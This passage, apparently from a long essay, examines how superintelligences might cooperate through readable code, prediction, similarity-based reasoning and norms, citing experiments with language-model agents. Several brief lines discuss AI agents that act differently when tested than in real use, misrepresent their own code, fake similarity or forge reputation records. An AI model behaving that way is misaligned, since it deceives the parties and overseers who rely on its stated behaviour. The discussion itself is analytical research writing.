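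The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform the agents they played, although they tried to exploit opponents more often and were the only ones that frequently used feints, code written mainly to mislead. When the researchers used the average scores to model how a population would evolve, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their score displaced the other two kinds.

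The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other by rewriting their programs between stages, and about 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, many agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which work because the programs meet for ten rounds and can retaliate. The experiment therefore shows that language models can use one another's code to improve their strategies, but it provides little evidence that they can reach program equilibrium in a single round, where retaliation is impossible.

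### Strategies written in prose

Glass replaced programs with short written descriptions. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Before deciding, the dictator can read the other player's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, makes the decision by working out what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The table lists five of the nine.

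| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. In the scoring, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units are worth 3.43 and sixty are worth 4.11, so a dictator gains only 0.68 by keeping all sixty instead of splitting them evenly, while the other player loses 3.43. If every unit were worth the same, sharing wouldn't increase the players' joint payoff.

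When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares only if the other would, so it is consistent for both to share or for neither to, as with two FairBots. FairBot settles this through logic, and Oesterheld's program through its small chance of cooperating outright, but nothing in Mirror's text settles it. The language model chose sharing, which Glass thinks is probably what the author of such a strategy would have intended. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78.

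Two of the most successful strategies refused to share with each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, which always shares, because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from an unconditional sharer, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. Both strategies still share with Mirror and with their own copies, and both take from Selfish. When Glass modelled strong selection for higher scores, about 80% of random starting populations settled into a state where Generous had almost died out. In the other 20%, Generous survived because Chivalry protected it. Nearly everyone shared in both states, so the conflict between the two strategies decided between almost equally good outcomes.

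The language model in the tournament came close to being an enforcer, because it read both strategies impartially and carried out the dictator's strategy exactly as written. A superintelligence could publish a generous description of itself and then act differently.

### Is a neural network readable?

The theorems assume that a program's code is available and that other programs can work out what it does. Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous lists of numbers called weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one network can't practically take another's weights as input and understand them. The list is too long, it has no obvious structure, and many different lists produce the same behaviour. For instance, swapping two artificial neurons along with all their connections changes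 the list but not what the network does, so CliqueBot would treat the two versions as different programs.

FairBot would ignore such differences, but it would need a proof about what the network will do. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine how every possible program behaves. This doesn't rule out a proof about a particular network, and a superintelligence might design itself so that others could prove things about it. But nobody has shown how to do this for a large network making open-ended decisions. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to connect their small programs to networks of this size. They hope that interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, will help.

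Simulation looks more promising, because an agent can run a network without understanding it. If A has a copy of B's weights, it can place the copy in the situation they are about to face and see what it does. However, B may be able to tell the simulation from the real encounter, and so cooperate when simulated and defect when it counts. Oesterheld's program would then cooperate with a defector every time. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing can deter bad behaviour only if a program can't distinguish tests from real use. To make the simulation convincing, A might also have to reproduce what B would see of A, including A's network.

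Either method also requires proof that each agent will run the code it shows. If B shows A a FairBot and then runs a program that always defects, A gets 0 and B gets 5. Two superintelligences would have to inspect each other's hardware or use tamper-resistant devices to rule this out, much as the rivals in the AI Futures Project's scenario did. Agents that read each other's code can remove the need for someone to punish a broken deal, but they still need to verify that code.

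Superintelligences might not need to make themselves readable if they delegated some decisions to simpler software. Lin and colleagues propose something similar for present-day AI, where language models write and revise strategies as ordinary source code that other models can read. In tests, this method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents forage together on a grid. Two superintelligences could write short programs to control a shared power station, and each could verify the other's program in full. But the programs would need complete control over the station. If either superintelligence could cut the cables or attack the other's data centres, proofs about the programs would be little help in predicting what the superintelligences would do. For decisions they couldn't delegate, they would have to rely on predicting each other.

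## Can they cooperate if they can only predict each other?

Superintelligences that can't read one another's code, or that live too far apart to exchange it, have to predict each other instead. Suppose A and B, on opposite sides of the galaxy, are each about to send probes to one of two stars. Each wants the star the other doesn't choose, and news of a launch would arrive too late to be useful. To predict B's choice, A has to work out which star B expects A to choose. That depends on what B thinks A expects B to choose, and so on without end. Making both agents more intelligent doesn't obviously help, because each then has a more intelligent agent to predict.

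If A stops after a few steps, as people usually do, it in effect assumes that B reasons one step fewer than it does. If B assumes the same about A, at least one of them is wrong. The simulating programs in the previous section escape a similar regress by occasionally cooperating without simulating the other side, but they need the other side's code to run.

### A grain of truth

If A and B meet repeatedly, they can learn to predict each other from experience. A starts with a list of ways B might behave, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches B. Its beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability, however small, to the way B really behaves. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player sees every move. They proved that if both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and both respond optimally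 to those beliefs, their predictions become accurate and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

An agent's total prediction error is limited even if it gives the truth only a tiny weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the agent's average prediction error, summed over all future rounds, can't exceed the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight it gives the truth. If w is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, as much surprise as 20 tosses of a fair coin.

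It is much harder to ensure that each agent's list of possible strategies includes the one the other actually uses. Suppose A lists 100 strategies B might use, and B lists 100 that A might use. A's best response to its list may be missing from B's list. If B adds it, B's beliefs change, and B's new best response may be missing from A's list. If A adds that one, A's best response may change again. The agents need lists that already contain the best responses to those same lists.

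Making the lists enormous doesn't solve the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. But no computer program can run AIXI, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't one it considers. Two real superintelligences could have a milder version of this problem. If each needs most of its capacity to choose its own actions, neither has room for a complete model of the other.

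### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues adapt AIXI into an "embedded" agent, which treats itself as part of the world. An ordinary learner has beliefs about its surroundings, including other agents, but treats its own actions as if they came from outside the world it is modeling. The embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's own actions along with everything else that happens. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, then updates its beliefs on both that action and what it observes next.

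Unlike other agents, this agent treats its own action as evidence. It may suspect that another agent reasons as it does, perhaps because one developer built both or because both found the same solution to the same problem. Its own decision to cooperate is then evidence that the other agent will cooperate too.

Two copies of an embedded agent can discover that they are alike this way. In an example by Meulemans and colleagues, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Each agent cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation can't explain any cooperation. Neither knows that it faces a copy, but each starts by giving that possibility some probability. Otherwise, it treats its partner's strategy as drawn independently from a pool. An agent gains 1 by cooperating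 with a copy, since the copy will do the same, and gains 1 by defecting against an independent partner. It should therefore cooperate once it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

Suppose each agent initially assigns a 10% probability to its partner being a copy, and an independent partner has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents defect in round 1. A copy was certain to do this, while an independent partner was only 50% likely to, so the odds that the partner is a copy double from 1:9 to 2:9. The odds double again each round, reaching 8:9 after three rounds and 16:9 (a 64% probability) after four. Both agents cooperate from round 5 onwards.

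If the agents start with too low a probability that they are copies of each other, they will defect forever. For example, if 5% of the strategies in the pool keep defecting for as long as their partner does, the odds can rise at most twentyfold, so the agents need a starting probability above about 4.8%. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability, on the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. A universe containing two copies of one agent takes roughly half as long to describe as one containing two different agents of similar complexity.

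Meulemans and colleagues also prove that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come to predict their universe, including themselves, with increasing accuracy. In repeated games, these agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others', and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies in a prisoner's dilemma played once can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. To show that a grain of truth is possible for agents this complex, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

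However, no computer could run this predictor, and all the agents have to consult the same one, which in effect fixes in advance what they expect of each other. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that practical versions would probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents see only part of what happens and are unsure what their actions will earn them, any set of non-random strategies can be an equilibrium of this kind, given suitable beliefs. For example, two superintelligences might each be convinced that disarming would ruin them. Both would then stay armed and predict each other perfectly, without ever testing that belief.

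### How much similarity is enough?

Superintelligences from rival developers would know they aren't copies, but they might still reason alike. Suppose two of them, A and B, play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the standard payoffs, and A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability q, whichever choice A makes.

- If A cooperates, it gets 3 with probability q and otherwise 0, an average of 3q.
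- If A defects, it gets 1 with probability q and otherwise 5, an average of q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

A does better on average by cooperating when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.71). If q is 0.8, A can expect 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. If q is 0.6, A can expect 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

The words "whichever choice A makes" are essential. Two agents that each defect 95% of the time for unrelated reasons will make the same choice in about 90% of rounds, far above the threshold, but A's choice is no evidence of B's. B has a 5% chance of cooperating whatever A does, so A can expect a payoff of 0.15 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. A long record of agreement is therefore not enough. A needs reason to think that whatever would lead it to cooperate would lead B to cooperate too.

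The threshold also depends on what B does when it fails to match A. The calculation above assumes that B does the opposite of A. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the agents have a usual strategy. If one departs from it, the other also departs with probability b and otherwise keeps to it. If both usually cooperate, A can expect 5 − 4b from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so cooperation is stable when b is above a half.

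Similarity may be less useful in large groups, since an agent has to consider whether all the others would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an agent's payoff in such an equilibrium can fall below the best it could get if all the agents acted alike. With two agents and b at 0.95, each agent's shortfall is at most 5% of the gap between its best and worst possible payoffs. With twenty agents, the limit is 62%. These are worst cases, and in some games the agents lose nothing.

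### Evidence without influence

The standard objection is that A should defect, because A's choice doesn't cause B's and A gets more by defecting whatever B does. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, in which an agent should judge an action only by its effects. In evidential decision theory, an agent should instead choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. If A and B are similar enough, A's cooperation is evidence that B will cooperate too.

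An action isn't always worth taking just because it would be evidence of a good outcome. Suppose a gene causes both a craving for chewing gum and a throat disease. Chewing gum is then evidence of the disease, but giving it up won't prevent the disease. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that someone who feels the craving already has this evidence, and learns nothing more by chewing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A may have no such evidence beforehand, because it can't tell what B will conclude until it has finished the same reasoning itself.

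In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a related argument for cooperating. If a symmetrical problem has one right answer, all perfect reasoners will find it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Since they do better if all cooperate, cooperating must be the right answer. Hofstadter called agents who reason this way "superrational". He then asked twenty friends to make a single choice that would count against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs used here in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. It seems that even Hofstadter's friends did not reason alike enough for superrationality to pay.

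Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view on different grounds. They accept causal decision theory for an agent that acts on a system from outside, like an engineer adjusting a machine. But they argue that an agent's deliberation is part of the world it is trying to predict, and that it predicts worse if it ignores what that deliberation reveals about similar agents. A causal theorist can accept all this and still deny that A has a reason to cooperate. On that view, pairs of evidential agents earn more because each is lucky to have a partner that cooperates, and either would have earned even more by defecting.

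Kundu and colleagues doubt that their work can settle which theory is right, but a population's cohesion depends on which one its members would follow. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models expressed more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. If that trend continued, superintelligences would be more open to this kind of cooperation, although a model may not act on the theory it favours.

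### Do language models cooperate with their copies?

Most models in Affonso's experiments treated their own copies much like other models. But the prompt described the partner only as another player, so the models had no obvious way to recognize a copy.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their counterparts ran the same model. The copies played single rounds without communicating, and each had instructions to maximise its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scoring matches the share of joint gains introduced earlier, with 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. Most of the smaller, openly available models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two leading models in the test, scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Every match was between copies, so the scores don't show how the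 models would have treated strangers.

Being alike hurt the players in games where they had to do different things, as in the choice between two stars. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible outcome, because the copies kept making the same choice. The smaller models also played in two teams of two or three agents each. When every agent had three possible actions, nearly all the models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of game.

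Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their partner, then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, the models appealed mainly to self-interest, and they used superrational arguments more as the score rose. They rarely expressed concern for the joint total.

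Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% and tended to reason as a causal decision theorist would, treating its partner as a separate agent it couldn't influence. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its rate fell back to zero at higher scores.

These results show that many models accept the argument from similarity, but not that they can tell when it applies. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised such scores as noise, but they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

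Scores based on real comparisons had a similar weakness. When the researchers measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to moral dilemmas or personality questions, the scores were high, and the models then achieved about 72% of the possible joint gains. When they used a very difficult academic exam instead, the scores were low and the models achieved less than 2%. The models were the same in both cases, so their actual similarity can't explain the difference. A superintelligence would presumably examine such a score more critically. It would also have reason to fake similarity, since a partner convinced that the two think alike will cooperate even if the superintelligence defects.

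### Agents that never meet

The argument from similarity applies even to agents that have no contact. Bostrom points out that if the universe has a certain simple shape and is much the same everywhere, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some of their superintelligences might reason much like ours, even if no signal could ever pass between them. Cooperation on this basis is called "evidential cooperation in large worlds".

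For example, the theorem-prover and the orchid-grower might live in galaxies that can never communicate, but the first values theorems wherever they are, and the second values orchids in the same way. Each can run its own galaxy only for its own goal, which is worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, or choose a compromise worth 7 to both. If both compromise, each gets 14, compared with 10 if both are selfish. With q defined as before, an agent can expect 7 + 7q from compromising and 10 + 7(1 − q) from being selfish. Compromising is better when q is above 5/7, which happens to be the same threshold as in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

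But these agents can never check whether q is that high. The copies in the repeated game started with a 10% suspicion and became confident by watching each other. Agents without contact have only their starting beliefs and can't use experience to correct any that are wrong.

The main doubt is whether differently built minds are similar enough. A vast number of partners could make up for a weak connection to each if an agent were the only one of its kind. Suppose a lone orchid-grower faced a thousand theorem-provers, and would lose 3 units of value by compromising and gain 7 for each prover that compromised. It could expect a net gain even if its decision raised each prover's chance of compromising by only 0.05 percentage points. But a large universe would also contain other orchid-growers, and they would probably be more like the first one than the provers are.

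Suppose there are a thousand growers and a thousand provers, and one grower's decision to compromise raises the chance that each other grower does so by 90 percentage points, but the chance for each prover by only 10. By the first grower's measure, the growers' compromises would lose about 2,700 in orchids and the provers' would gain only 700. To break even, the decision would have to raise each prover's chance by about 39 points. In a large population, whether compromise is worthwhile depends on how strongly an agent's decision is linked to those of unlike agents compared with those of similar ones, and adding more of both kinds doesn't change that.

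Prediction might let agents cooperate even if they aren't alike. Bostrom suggests that the members of a cosmic host could coordinate by modelling one another's choices and basing their own on what they expect. The theorem-prover might plant orchids in its galaxy only if it expects the orchid-grower to prove theorems in return. It wouldn't have to resemble the grower to predict it, just as a chess player can predict a weaker opponent without playing like one. In Bostrom's account, one member of the host may also want an outsider to behave in a certain way because it expects another member to model the outsider and respond.

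This proposal brings back the regress of mutual prediction, and this time the agents can't learn from experience. Both the prover and the grower would have to work out which minds are likely to arise elsewhere and how they would choose. The grower would also have to treat its own choice as evidence of what the prover had predicted. If the grower followed causal decision theory, it would plant only orchids, because nothing it did could affect the prover.

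Superintelligences built on Earth would be in a better position, since they could observe each other and might have learned from much the same text. But cooperation rates varied widely in Affonso's experiments, so shared training doesn't ensure similar choices. Minds from separate galaxies would share no training data, so any link between their choices would have to come from the reasoning itself.

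## How would norms form among them, and who would uphold them?

Agents are easier to predict when they follow shared rules. The two superintelligences that wanted to send probes to different stars would have had no difficulty if both had known that the older agent always takes the nearer star. Rules like this can arise without a designer or a treaty, but they last for different reasons.

A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who prefers the left will still drive on the right, and nobody has to enforce the rule. A norm is a standard that agents expect one another to meet, and that they uphold by sanction or restraint. Agents need norms where one of them could gain by breaking a shared rule. Suppose ten superintelligences share a power station, each with a daily limit on the power it may use. Any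 of them could do more by exceeding its limit, so the limit is a norm only if the others would respond, perhaps by refusing to trade with the offender.

Under domination, a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. If one of the ten can cut off the others' power with little harm to itself, the others may keep to their limits out of fear. This looks the same as a norm until the strongest agent exceeds its own limit or loses its advantage. If the limits were a norm, the others would sanction that agent as they would anyone else, and they would still keep to the limits after it weakened. Under domination, it could take what it liked, and the others would ignore the limits once it weakened.

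### How a convention spreads and tips

Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each has to name the same star. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent whose name is used by a fraction p of the population can expect 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points, so the best name is the most common one. The agents can settle on one name without working this out. If each copies whatever name has recently succeeded, a name that gets a small lead by chance will gain users and succeed more often, until everyone has adopted it.

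After that, no agent gains by changing alone, even if it would prefer another name. But a minority committed to using a new name whatever the others do can sometimes overturn the old one. Suppose each ordinary agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. If 15% of a large population is committed to the new name, an ordinary agent will occasionally meet three committed agents in five encounters and switch. But only about 6% of ordinary agents will be using the new name at any time, which is too few to convert the rest, so the old name survives. The tipping point is about 16.5%. If 17% are committed, each agent that switches makes others more likely to switch, until almost everyone uses the new name.

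The tipping point, the share of agents who must commit to a new convention before the rest adopt it, depends on how agents remember and imitate. Theoretical models put it anywhere between 10% and 40% (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*), while controlled experiments with people support about 25%. The tipping point matters more when a convention favours somebody. If the older agent always gets the nearer star, younger agents have a reason to commit to the opposite rule and try to reach the tipping point.

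### Naming games between language models

Ashery and colleagues had four language models play the naming game, scored as described above. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and chose from ten letters. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population. Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

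Some letters became the norm far more often than others, partly because individual models preferred them from the start. But a bias could also emerge from the interaction. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M split almost evenly on their first choice. But an agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, returned to M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, agents returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M 56% of the time, and this lead was self-reinforcing. A developer who tested a single agent with no history would have missed this bias.

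The bias also moved the tipping point, making it easier for a committed minority to overturn a convention the model was biased against. The threshold was lowest with Llama 3, where one committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) was enough in one case. It was highest with Llama 2, where one case required 67%, a majority of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker of two conventions without any committed agents.

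In a large enough population, these biases can determine which convention the agents adopt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up study that simulated larger populations using choice probabilities taken from four models. Above a certain size, every population that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A very large population of similar superintelligences might therefore have fewer conventions open to it than a small one, and an outsider who knew its biases could predict which it would adopt.

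### Agreement without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the naming game's reward for matching. Each agent began with one of two meaningless opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone's current opinions and chose again, with no instruction to agree and no memory of earlier rounds.

Nearly all the models followed the same rule. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

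P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 77%, and the majority grows. If β is 1, the probability is just under 60%, and the majority slowly melts away. Complete agreement requires a β of at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

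For most models, β fell as the group grew, until the agents could no longer agree in a reasonable time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When De Marzo and colleagues let a disagreeing group of 150 Llama agents split by opinion, it kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

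In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, a news report on this work, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that it shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warns that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful collective state through conformity alone. But the agents in this work had no reason to resist the majority, since neither opinion was better for anyone, so a population that can agree on a letter may still be unable to keep its members from taking too much power.

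### Who pays for punishment?

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how norms form by simulating agents that could cheat and could punish cheats. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts his simulation to language models. An agent gains 30 points by cheating, loses 90 if it is punished, and loses 20 each time it punishes another agent. Cheating therefore gains an agent points on average unless the chance of punishment is at least one in three. Agents that don't cheat would all like the chance to be that high, but each would rather keep its 20 points and leave the punishing to others. If they all do this, cheats go unpunished and every agent ends up cheating.

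Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which agents punish those who fail to punish cheats. If a bystander also loses 90 points when punished, and loses 20 by punishing a cheat, it does better to punish the cheat when its chance of being punished for doing nothing is above 22%. But an agent loses 20 points by punishing a bystander too, so those who don't punish bystanders may themselves have to be punished, and so on. Axelrod's model avoids this regress by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness, which sets how readily it punishes both cheats and bystanders. A superintelligence could separate the two, and might punish cheats while others were watching but leave bystanders alone.

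Agents can also punish by withholding help, which saves the punisher resources. In the donor game, one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b, and the two never meet again. Giving can still benefit the giver if their reputation for it persuades others to give to them. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain that a rule of helping only those who have helped others is stable against selfish agents if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. If b is twice c, agents must know their partners' reputations more than half the time for the rule to be stable.

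If reputation depends only on how often an agent refuses to help, an agent that helps everybody, including the selfish, does just as well as one that discriminates. Nothing then stops indiscriminate helpers from becoming common, and selfish agents can exploit them once they are. The remedy is for reputation to depend also on whom an agent refused, so that refusing a generous agent damages its reputation but refusing a selfish one does not. This requires a great deal of reliable information, because an agent has to know how its partner's past partners behaved too. Superintelligences could probably keep such records easily, but they would also have reason to forge them.

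### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes had twelve copies of a model play the donor game for twelve rounds. Recipients got twice what donors gave up. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and did five such runs for each of three models.

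Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over the generations, those based on GPT-4o grew less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change. The Claude agents grew more generous in only three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, while in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity is doomed to mutual selfishness, but five runs are too few to establish this. Claude's gains were smaller when donors could see only one step back instead of three.

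In another version, donors could spend resources to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's low rate could reflect effective deterrence, since a credible threat should rarely need to be carried out, or it could reflect a reluctance to punish.

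Selection may not have caused the trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model might have drifted in its own direction even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that adds the missing control, a condition without selection, but in a market instead of a donor game.

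### When enforcement wastes the gains

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested enforcement in a group by having seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and could contribute some to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share a pool, each token contributed returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent gives nothing. Before contributing, each agent chose whether to join a group with sanctions, where members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. Agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

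If everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, each agent would get 52 tokens per round, including 20 set aside for sanctions. If nobody contributed, each would get 40. The table compares some of the averages with those of people in an earlier experiment.

| | Contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
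| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People relied mainly on punishment, but the most cooperative models almost never punished. They rewarded one another instead, which transfers tokens without destroying any. GPT-4o agents contributed well without punishing, so they may not have needed a norm. Because these agents were already willing to contribute, the results don't show whether a group could control an unwilling agent.

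The o3-mini agents show how enforcement can fail even when most members comply. Their contributions should have brought each of them about 47.5 tokens per round, but they received 37 because each act of punishment destroyed four tokens in total. They would have had more if they had all contributed nothing and punished no one. On the measure of cohesion introduced earlier, their share of the possible joint gains was about −25%. Superintelligences that punished every small breach could likewise lose more by enforcing a norm than they gained from it.

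### When the punishers are punished

Horiguchi and colleagues looked for metanorms directly. Seven GPT-4 agents either took a test, worth about 50 points, or cheated for about 30 more. They then saw everyone's scores, talked, and could punish anyone by name. The experimenters assigned each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness from 1 to 7. Agents punished most when both levels were high, but even then nobody punished anyone in two of the ten runs, while in some others nearly everyone punished someone.

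In two of these ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were punished for it. The other agents judged that punishing cheats when everyone was cheating disrupted the group's order. In two more runs, a cheat retaliated on behalf of another cheat. Horiguchi and colleagues regard such punishment of punishers as a type of metanorm, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that agents can form metanorms through conversation alone. But Axelrod proposed a metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish cheats, and Horiguchi and colleagues describe no run in which that happened.

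The result fits a more general finding that Anagnou and Salge cite. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whether or not the behaviour benefits the group. A metanorm strengthens whatever rule it protects, so superintelligences could enforce a wasteful rule on one another indefinitely, each complying because the others would punish it for stopping.

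### Voting on a rule

A group might avoid this trap by choosing its rules openly. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents fish in a shared lake. The agents didn't know the formula linking their effort to the state of the lake and had to learn from results. They could give up some of their own resources to punish others. After each round, each agent proposed a rule in plain language, the group voted, and everyone received the winning rule. A society collapsed when the fish ran out or an agent starved. The experimenters capped each run at 50 rounds.

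To see what helped, the researchers removed parts of this system from societies of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B agents. Societies with no voting and no view of how other agents were doing lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Letting agents see others' results and imitate the successful raised the average only to 17.6. Societies with voting but no imitation averaged 27.1 rounds, and those among them whose agents began with selfish attitudes averaged 38.2. Societies with both would have lasted about 23 rounds on average, if the overall average of 21 covers all four versions equally.

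Imitation probably helped so little because the agent that overfishes looks the most successful until the lake is empty. Imitation can spread a convention quickly when agents only need to match each other, but it can also spread norm violations. Voting wasn't reliable either. With voting alone, GPT-4o societies lasted only 16.7 rounds, about half as long as the others. Rules adopted by vote also need enforcement. In a simpler simulation without language models, Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds, and cooperation soon collapsed.

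In all these experiments, the agents had roughly equal powers to punish. No agent could take three tokens from others while being immune itself. The results therefore reveal little about domination, which might be the likelier outcome if one superintelligence became much stronger than its neighbours. (Norms between powers too far apart to police each other are a separate problem.)

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, shows AI agents interacting outside the laboratory. It works like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. They run on an open-source program called OpenClaw, and by default each agent fetches a list of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows them.

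The site reported 1.5 million registrations, but in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented in the first eight months. A security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

Three studies of the early months reached conclusions that seem to conflict because they measured different things. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents converge on the norms of their communities and enforce them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no robust socialisation, which it defines as agents changing their behaviour because of sustained interaction. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the site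 has the form of a social network without the function.

| Study | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
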